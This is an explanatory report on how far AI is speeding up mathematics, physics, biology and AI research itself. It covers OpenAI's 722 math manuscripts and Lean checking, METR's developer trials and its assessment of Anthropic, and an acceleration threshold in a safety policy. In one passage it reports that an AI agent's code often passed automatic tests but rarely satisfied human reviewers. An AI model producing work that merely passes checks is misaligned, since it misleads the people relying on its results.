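On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

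The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 results. OpenAI lists 63% of them, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which an AI system might find by trying many possibilities.

One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out only a thin, narrowing region of the other possible positions. The model proved, in 199 pages, that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

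The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. The result on the zeta function came from a different procedure and probably used far more computing. The average also leaves out failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress, and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. That is still very little for problems that specialists had failed to solve, in some cases for decades.

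### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally check a new proof by reading it, which for a long paper can take an expert weeks or months. As recently as February 2026, after trying a model on ten research-level problems, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that it was hard to tell whether the proofs were correct without expert review.

The proof checker Lean removes most of that work. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones, and rejects a proof with a gap. An AI system can submit a proof, read the error message, repair the faulty step and resubmit without waiting for anyone. This gives it the same kind of quick feedback that AlphaEvolve gets from an evaluator.

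Until recently, translating a research paper into Lean was slow work for specialists. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. OpenAI's model wrote Lean proofs for all ten results in a smaller release that August, and about 45% of the October manuscripts came with some Lean code.

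The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Errors can spread quickly when a model builds on its own work, because a large batch of papers may rest on a few results that nobody has read closely. For example, the release's 62-page paper about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other papers in the same batch.

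Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot this mistake at once, but there are about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand in the statement of another theorem with a recent computer-checked proof, a huge one that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry.

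Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI published whatever code was ready and didn't claim that it always covered the main theorem.

Confirming that a Lean statement matches a paper's claim is still much faster than checking the proof. If an expert needs 40 hours to referee a paper and two to compare the statements, refereeing 722 papers would take more than 14 working years. Comparing the statements would take about nine months, provided every paper came with a complete Lean proof.

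Mathematicians also have to understand the results before they can use them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome the new tools but warn that rushing to put everything into Lean could do lasting damage. Producing correct theorems faster will therefore speed up mathematics by less than the number of theorems suggests, unless AI also takes over explaining and applying them.

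### Calculations in physics

Physicists have no general equivalent of Lean, but many of their problems end in a formula or a number that others can compare with their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

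The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in their own solutions. For this kind of task, the model may already be more accurate than the people checking it. But these were well-defined problems, and a physicist also has to decide which calculation is worth doing and whether the theory behind it describes the real world.

In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed too little about the method behind its October mathematics for anyone to tell whether the success would carry over to other fields. Marcus suggests that the method might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. The physics test shows that strong performance extends beyond problems with a formal proof checker, though it used a different model and its problems still had definite answers. Marcus also says that nobody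 knows the failure rate, but OpenAI's count of about 4,000 attempts allows at least a rough estimate.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Biological hypotheses are expensive to test, but an AI system can still look for promising ones in published work, an approach that goes back to the information scientist Don Swanson. As King recounts, Swanson noticed in 1986 that some papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity, while others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper connected fish oil to the syndrome directly, but Swanson proposed from these links that it might help treat it.

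*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, which runs this kind of search with several AI agents. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs and gives each a rating, as in chess. Other agents combine and improve the highest-rated hypotheses. The ratings take the place of AlphaEvolve's evaluator, but they come from a language model's judgement, so a false hypothesis can be rated highly because it is persuasive.

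The researchers tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers, and the system's top-rated answer was right about 78% of the time. This test didn't measure how often top-rated new hypotheses are right, but collaborating laboratories confirmed some of the system's proposals in cultured cells, including possible new uses for existing drugs against leukaemia.

The best-known claim about time saved comes from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London. The group had spent about ten years finding out that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses, which lets the DNA enter different hosts. Before publishing this, the group asked the co-scientist how the DNA spreads, and after two days the same explanation was at the top of its list.

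The AI did not do all of the group's ten years of research in two days, because those years included the experiments that showed the explanation was true. Part of the answer was also already public, since the group had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take viral tails, and the question itself came from the group's own discovery. Penadés has said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, which seems plausible if the group had believed it enough to test it first.

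### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Agents that read the literature suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, another agent analysed the data, and Robin used the results to propose the next round of tests. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

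The project took about two and a half months from the first idea to a finished paper. That time was measured, but no other team did the same work without Robin, so we can't calculate a speed-up. Robin didn't speed up the laboratory work. The evidence for its accuracy comes mainly from tests in cells, which can't show whether ripasudil helps patients.

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. A user gives it a dataset and a goal, and its agents spend up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses, but they do no laboratory work. A shared record of their findings guides each new round. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads about 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses in an average run.

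Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports and judged 79% of them accurate. They rated as accurate about 86% of the statements based on data analysis and 82% of those from the literature, but only 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. Interpretations are usually the most valuable part of a report, so the overall figure makes the system look somewhat better than it is.

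Kosmos's developers say that one run does about six months of a scientist's work. This figure is an average of what their collaborators thought the same work would have taken them. As a check, the developers assumed that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis:

1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours = 707 hours

That's about four months of 40-hour weeks. The total counts everything Kosmos did, useful or not. A scientist who knew the field might read 50 of the papers, do 20 of the analyses and reach the same conclusion in little more than a week. They might miss something in the other 1,450 papers, so the extra reading has some value, but hardly 15 minutes' worth per paper.

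Checking the reports also takes time. The three reports averaged 34 statements each. If a scientist needs half a day to check each statement, a 12-hour run creates 17 days of work. This could still be worthwhile if the report contains an important discovery.

### The enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. If all the agents worked the whole time, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years at a full-time job.

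In early October, however, nobody knew what the system did. The agents could search existing sequences quickly because the sequences were already in a computer. To learn what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them, mix them with other molecules or put them into cells, and see what happens. The 21 hours therefore cover only the search for a candidate, and we can't infer much from them about how long it will take to understand the candidate or turn it into a useful tool.

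The discovery also led to a dispute over who made it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the company suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

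Both accounts could be accurate. Two teams that search the same databases for similar things may well find the same enzymes, and the first to find them isn't always the first to announce them. But the dispute makes it harder to estimate the agents' speed, because it leaves their starting point unclear. They did most of the search themselves if they began with a broad instruction to look for something interesting, but if people told them which families of enzymes to examine, part of the work happened before the 21 hours began.

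### Why time savings are hard to measure

Companies usually announce successes. OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the total cost of finding ten solutions at about $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Li notes that published reports of scientists using GPT-5 are also selected examples, and are presented as such. The October release was better because it gave the number of attempts.

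Suppose an AI system works for one day on a problem that would take a person 100 days, and succeeds 9.3% of the time, the rate in the October release. When it succeeds, it is 100 times as fast as a person. But someone who needs a particular problem solved spends a day trying the system and then, in about 91% of cases, still has to do the 100 days of work. That averages about 92 days, a speed-up of only 1.09. A field that would welcome a solution to any of 4,000 problems gets one about every 11 days of machine time, more than nine times as fast as a person. Even that may overstate the speed-up, since the problems the system solves are probably easier than the rest.

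Prior work also makes an AI system look faster, because the measured time leaves out what other people did first. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. Mathematicians routinely build on each other's work, and using a known trick somewhere unexpected is a real contribution. But the three hours of computing don't include the years it took to develop the trick. If an AI system depends on existing human ideas and doesn't add new ones, its early pace may not last.

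It is harder for outsiders to see how much people steered the AI, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs. In biology, people did much more. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the co-scientist, Robin and a system that designed antibody-like molecules against the virus that causes COVID-19. In every case, people chose the problem and ran the physical experiments. The review found no verified case of an AI agent making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment entirely by itself. King would say that Adam did this with yeast genes long ago, so whether it has happened depends partly on how much human preparation one allows.

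AI can move work from the people who produce results to the people who check them. The developer of a system records the hours saved, while referees and other laboratories do the extra checking. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports concern among mathematicians that AI will threaten peer review. A fair test would fix the list of problems in advance, record every prompt, count the failures and include the hours people spend checking. None of the claimed savings in biology comes from such a test.

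### Where output has surged

Zitnik contrasts the slow tests of biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where checking a result takes almost no time. The table compares checking times for the kinds of results above. The times are rough, and individual cases vary widely.

| Kind of result | How people confirm it | Time for one check | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Run the proof checker and read the statement | Minutes to days | The theorem is true |
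| Better algorithm or arrangement | Run the evaluator | Seconds to hours | It beats the previous best |
| Physics calculation | Compare it with an independent calculation | Hours to days | The answer follows from the theory |
| Pattern in existing data | Repeat the analysis | Hours to days | The pattern is in those data |
| New drug or enzyme | Run experiments, then trials for a drug | Weeks to years | It works under the conditions tested |

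Math and biology differ in more than how quickly results can be checked. A correct proof settles the question it addresses, while each success in biology leads to another, slower test. A pattern in existing data may be real and still have another explanation, and a drug that works in cells often fails in patients. Biologists also need information that isn't in any computer yet. OpenAI's model could prove theorems because the definitions and rules of logic already determined whether they were true. Reasoning about the DNA databases might not have been enough to learn what Anthropic's enzymes do, because the necessary experiments might not have been done.

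Some parts of biology are closer to mathematics in this respect. Where laboratories have already collected more data than people have had time to study, as with DNA sequences, AI systems can make a lot of progress before they need another experiment. Some parts of mathematics will be harder for AI systems than the October release suggests, because people had already stated the 4,000 problems precisely. Nobody has an automatic test for whether a new definition or question will prove fruitful.

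## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI development should be an early test of the argument that computing power can speed up research, because its experiments are computations. To try a new training method, a researcher writes code, trains a small model and compares the scores. AI systems can do all of this without a laboratory or a robot, so if they can speed up any kind of research, they should be able to speed up this kind.

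AI's effect on the speed of AI research is still hard to measure. Researchers have timed programmers, polled staff, counted lines of code and tracked how fast one company's models improve. The last method comes closest to measuring the pace of progress, but outsiders can check very little of it.

### Timing programmers

The best-known trial found that AI made programmers slower. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2025), although the developers believed it was speeding them up by about 20%, according to Kwa. METR also gave a few of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely satisfied a human reviewer.

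The models in that trial are long out of date, and METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

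METR thinks the true gain was larger, because developers kept the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them admitted to holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others refused to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

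This kind of selection can hide most of a speed-up. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 4%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to about 19.

Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. METR now regards the results as very weak evidence of the size of the gain. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which it assigns the tasks. Assigning tasks would prevent developers from selecting them, but the tasks might not resemble the work developers would choose to do.

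### Asking the staff

Surveys avoid these problems by asking people how much AI helps them. At Anthropic, the answers have risen quickly. According to wunan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, the heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, so a few very high answers pulled up the average. The March 2026 poll gave about 4 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff put the gain from the company's best internal model at about 12 times. They answered that last question with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

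People may also mean different things by "12 times". Redwood Research takes a fourfold gain to mean a researcher uplift of 4, which covers all the staff's work, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many employees would help less, since a team of four rarely gets four times as much done as one person. Someone answering a quick poll might instead be thinking only of the tasks that AI now does in minutes.

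In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) tried to separate these ideas by asking one question about speed and three about the value of the work. METR considers surveys a cheap complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February. It objected to the size, wording and coarse questions of the company's staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

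The sixfold rise in the answers, from 2 to 12, is perhaps more informative than the answers themselves, because it would still be real if staff always exaggerated by the same factor. But it is weak evidence too, because Anthropic asked different people in different ways each time.

### A race to train a small model

Public contests are a way to measure research progress without relying on anyone's opinion. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, using the same type and number of processors. Each record comes with the code that produced it. In an April 2026 study listed in *Notes*, its series of rough research updates, METR sorted the contributions to the speedrun by whether people or AI agents made them.

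The speedrun measures progress in training methods directly, unlike trials of programmers. It also suits AI agents unusually well, because each run is short and gives a clear score, as in AlphaEvolve's searches. Some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so faster progress on the speedrun might not carry over to the models that companies sell.

To estimate how much agents sped up the contest, METR would also need to know how fast the record would have fallen without them. If agents supplied half of the improvements but people would soon have found the same ones, agents barely sped it up. But if improvements were getting harder to find, records might have kept coming at a steady pace only because AI was helping a lot.

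### Eight times as much code

Inside a company, code is easier to count than ideas. Kwa took Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person and asked how much more research it implied. The simplest version of the calculation uses an economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of research time that people spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median answer in an informal survey. If AI helps only with coding, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The result depends heavily on a. If coding took 30% of the time, the uplift would be 1.9.

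Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular elasticity of substitution between code and other work, but this assumption matters very little. If extra code is of limited use without more thinking and planning, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for total code to rise eightfold. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour would produce the same total. The table shows the results for three elasticities, with a set to one half.

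| Elasticity of substitution | Code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa converted researcher uplift into the pace of progress using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 gives a progress multiplier of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. A multiplier of 2 would require an uplift of about 3.5.

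This 1.77 multiplier applies only to progress in methods. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If better methods accounted for two thirds of earlier progress and larger training runs for the rest, the overall multiplier would be about 1.5. On the same assumption, a fourfold uplift would give an overall multiplier of about 1.76, close to Redwood Research's estimate of 1.75.

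The argument's weakest assumption is that new code is as useful as old code. AI tends to write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that, after allowing for both effects, the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. With these corrections, the Cobb-Douglas calculation gives much smaller numbers.

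| Assumption about the new code | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Multiplier for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's example | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters, although the newer models were not much wordier than the old ones. Kwa also assumed that AI helped only with code, which is too pessimistic. But research would have sped up less if researchers are writing more code simply because it has become more fun, or if the gains went mainly to staff who don't do research.

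Kwa personally estimated an uplift of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Rush objected to drawing so much from a single measure. That criticism seems fair, since plausible corrections to the line count could bring the uplift below 2.

### Has progress itself sped up?

Another approach is to ignore how researchers work and measure how fast the models improve. The difficulty is that models take different tests, and developers drop old tests once most models can pass them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A similar index that it built for mathematics shows how this can work. It assumes that

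chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Software finds the values that best fit all the results, which puts models that never took the same test on one scale.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model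 completes half the time). Two straight lines fit these three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers hadn't focused on training them for these conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can use reinforcement learning.

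The acceleration in 2024 coincided with a new type of model and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so progress can speed up a great deal without AI doing the research. Showing that AI is responsible for a speedup requires evidence from inside an AI company.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. These staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR never asked to try the unreleased models.

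Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. The comparison period begins around the time of the earlier acceleration that Epoch found, so the doubling is relative to a pace that was already fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

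The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range is wide because ability has no natural unit, so a different assumption about difficulty can stretch one end of the scale and shrink the other. If a model's score rises 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, progress has doubled only if a point means the same throughout the scale.

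The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier public estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and then continued at its old pace, though Mowshowitz says one could argue this from the public models alone. A mixture is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and shows that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research without significant help from AI. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

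When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide to real ability. If the first explanation is right, there is much less acceleration to explain.

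Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction affected them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

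This makes the doubling an expert judgement more than a published measurement. The public index supports some acceleration but is too imprecise to distinguish 1.1 from 2.9. Readers who accept a figure near 2 are relying on METR's reading of documents they can't see, which METR itself called far from ideal. The finding also covers only tasks with clear answers. The summary in the Associated Press story carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit and says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

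### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, AI assistance alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR was much less sure of the 80%, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure.

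The interviews suggest how AI might speed up research. One researcher said that programming a single idea could once take up to two days, so staff skipped some experiments, but now they test many more. Another, however, thought hiring was probably the main reason for the faster pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a sensible company buys more experiment compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute. If labour and experiment compute rose by the same factor, then under Kwa's exponents labour would account for only 55% of the resulting gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below 50%.

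This depends on how much computing power Anthropic added. Tadepalli infers an increase from the company's incentives, whereas Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that the growth of computing power hasn't sped up. Even if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic may have bought the extra processors because AI had made them more useful. AI would then have indirectly caused the whole gain, but it could not have produced that gain without the extra processors.

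Another check is to calculate how much researcher uplift the doubling requires. Ajeya Cotra, who built the forecasting model for Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, did this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), without having seen the redacted evidence. Larger training runs account for part of overall progress, so Cotra estimated that methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, then widened the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift must be the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thought the uplift needed by October might be about 10, close to the 12 in the staff poll.

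Less demanding assumptions give a lower number. In the next table, the assumptions are that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, that labour's exponent is 0.55, and that better methods supplied two thirds of earlier progress. There is no adjustment for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace from AI's share alone | Pace of progress in methods | Researcher uplift needed |
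|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 8.7 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 lies between the second and third rows, which is plausible because the models improved over the following months. On these assumptions, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress about three times as fast, more than METR's highest estimate. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the staff were exaggerating or finding new ideas has become much harder, as Cotra suspects.

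### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already committed to watching for a doubling in the rate of progress. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

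In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

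METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little when the estimates are this uncertain, and a company that waits for a clear measurement above 2 could pass the threshold months before saying so.

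Anthropic changed its position in November. Early that month it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

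Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how strictly one reads the second condition. On the looser reading, it has if overall progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the main cause. On the stricter reading, AI has to produce the entire doubling, but METR's central figures imply a multiplier of only about 1.7 or 1.8, and Tadepalli's correction would lower it to less than 1.5.

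## Would a shortage of computing power hold AI research back?

A company that automated its AI research could soon have far more AI researchers than its chips could run experiments for. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI systems that capable need about as much computing power as today's models. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. But machine-learning researchers test ideas mostly by training models, and a bigger workforce doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

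### Nine hundred times more labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. The company's computing power would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

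The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

Even a factor of 20 is small for a 900-fold increase in labour. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into progress, raises labour to the power 0.55 and gives a factor of 42. The interviewees were therefore more pessimistic than a formula that already allows for limited computing power. But there were only five of them, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and they spoke in March 2024, before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies.

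### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists often describe this kind of shortage with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of progress in methods, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight α measures how much compute matters now, so that 1% more compute makes progress about α% faster. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ, by

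σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the two inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

To find the limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. For example, 1,000 to the power −1 is 0.001. The labour term eventually vanishes and leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 1/2) and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2, so no amount of labour can more than double the pace. There is no ceiling when ρ is positive or when it is 0, which gives the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used.

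| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling if compute's weight is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | None | None |

The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 covers most of the third column, so their guesses rule out very little.

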